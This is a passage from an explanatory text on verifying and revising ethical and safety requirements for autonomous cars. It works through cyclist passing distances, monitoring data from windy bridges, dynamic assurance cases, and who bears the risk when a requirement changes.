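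Vague rules can also hide a dilemma. "Keep an appropriate distance from the cyclist" and "keep an appropriate distance from oncoming vehicles" never contradict each other. Suppose the rules instead require 1.5 metres and 1 metre. A car 2 metres wide then needs 4.5 metres between the cyclist and an oncoming lorry. If only 4 metres are available and another rule requires the car to overtake within 30 seconds, the checker can find the conflict. The rule writers then have to decide whether to make the car wait or reduce one of the distances.

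### Revising a requirement with data from the road

Monitoring can reveal some of the situations that a requirement failed to account for. Suppose a company requires its cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres because it assumes that cyclists rarely move sideways by more than half a metre. Its cars record 200,000 passes, and cyclists move farther than that in 200 of them. Half of those 200 happened on windy bridges, which account for only 10,000 passes. The rate is 1 in 100 on the bridges and 1 in 1,900 elsewhere, so the company's assumption fails on the bridges.

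The company could add a rule that cars must leave 2 metres on exposed bridges and wait if there isn't room. It would need to check the new rule against the existing ones, since waiting may conflict with a rule against holding up traffic. It would then repeat the tests, update the assurance case and find out whether the change affects the car's approval. This depends on the company having recorded the passes, which EU rules don't require when no collision or emergency follows.

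Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect that a car no longer brakes as quickly as it should, but its data alone doesn't determine whether the new requirement should be to brake earlier, avoid dangerous conditions or stop driving. They think an autonomous system should itself check whether changes in its surroundings or its own learning have weakened its original verification, and respond if they have, for example by alerting its users. They describe "dynamic assurance cases", which include information that may change after deployment, as a step towards this.

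If a deployed car's behaviour conflicts with its ethics requirements, Menon and Alexander would have developers reconsider the moral question as well as the technical one, going back to identify what people expect of the car in that environment. On the bridge, the wider gap might bring passengers closer to oncoming lorries. The recordings can help engineers estimate how much risk this moves from cyclists to passengers, but someone still has to decide whether the passengers should bear it.
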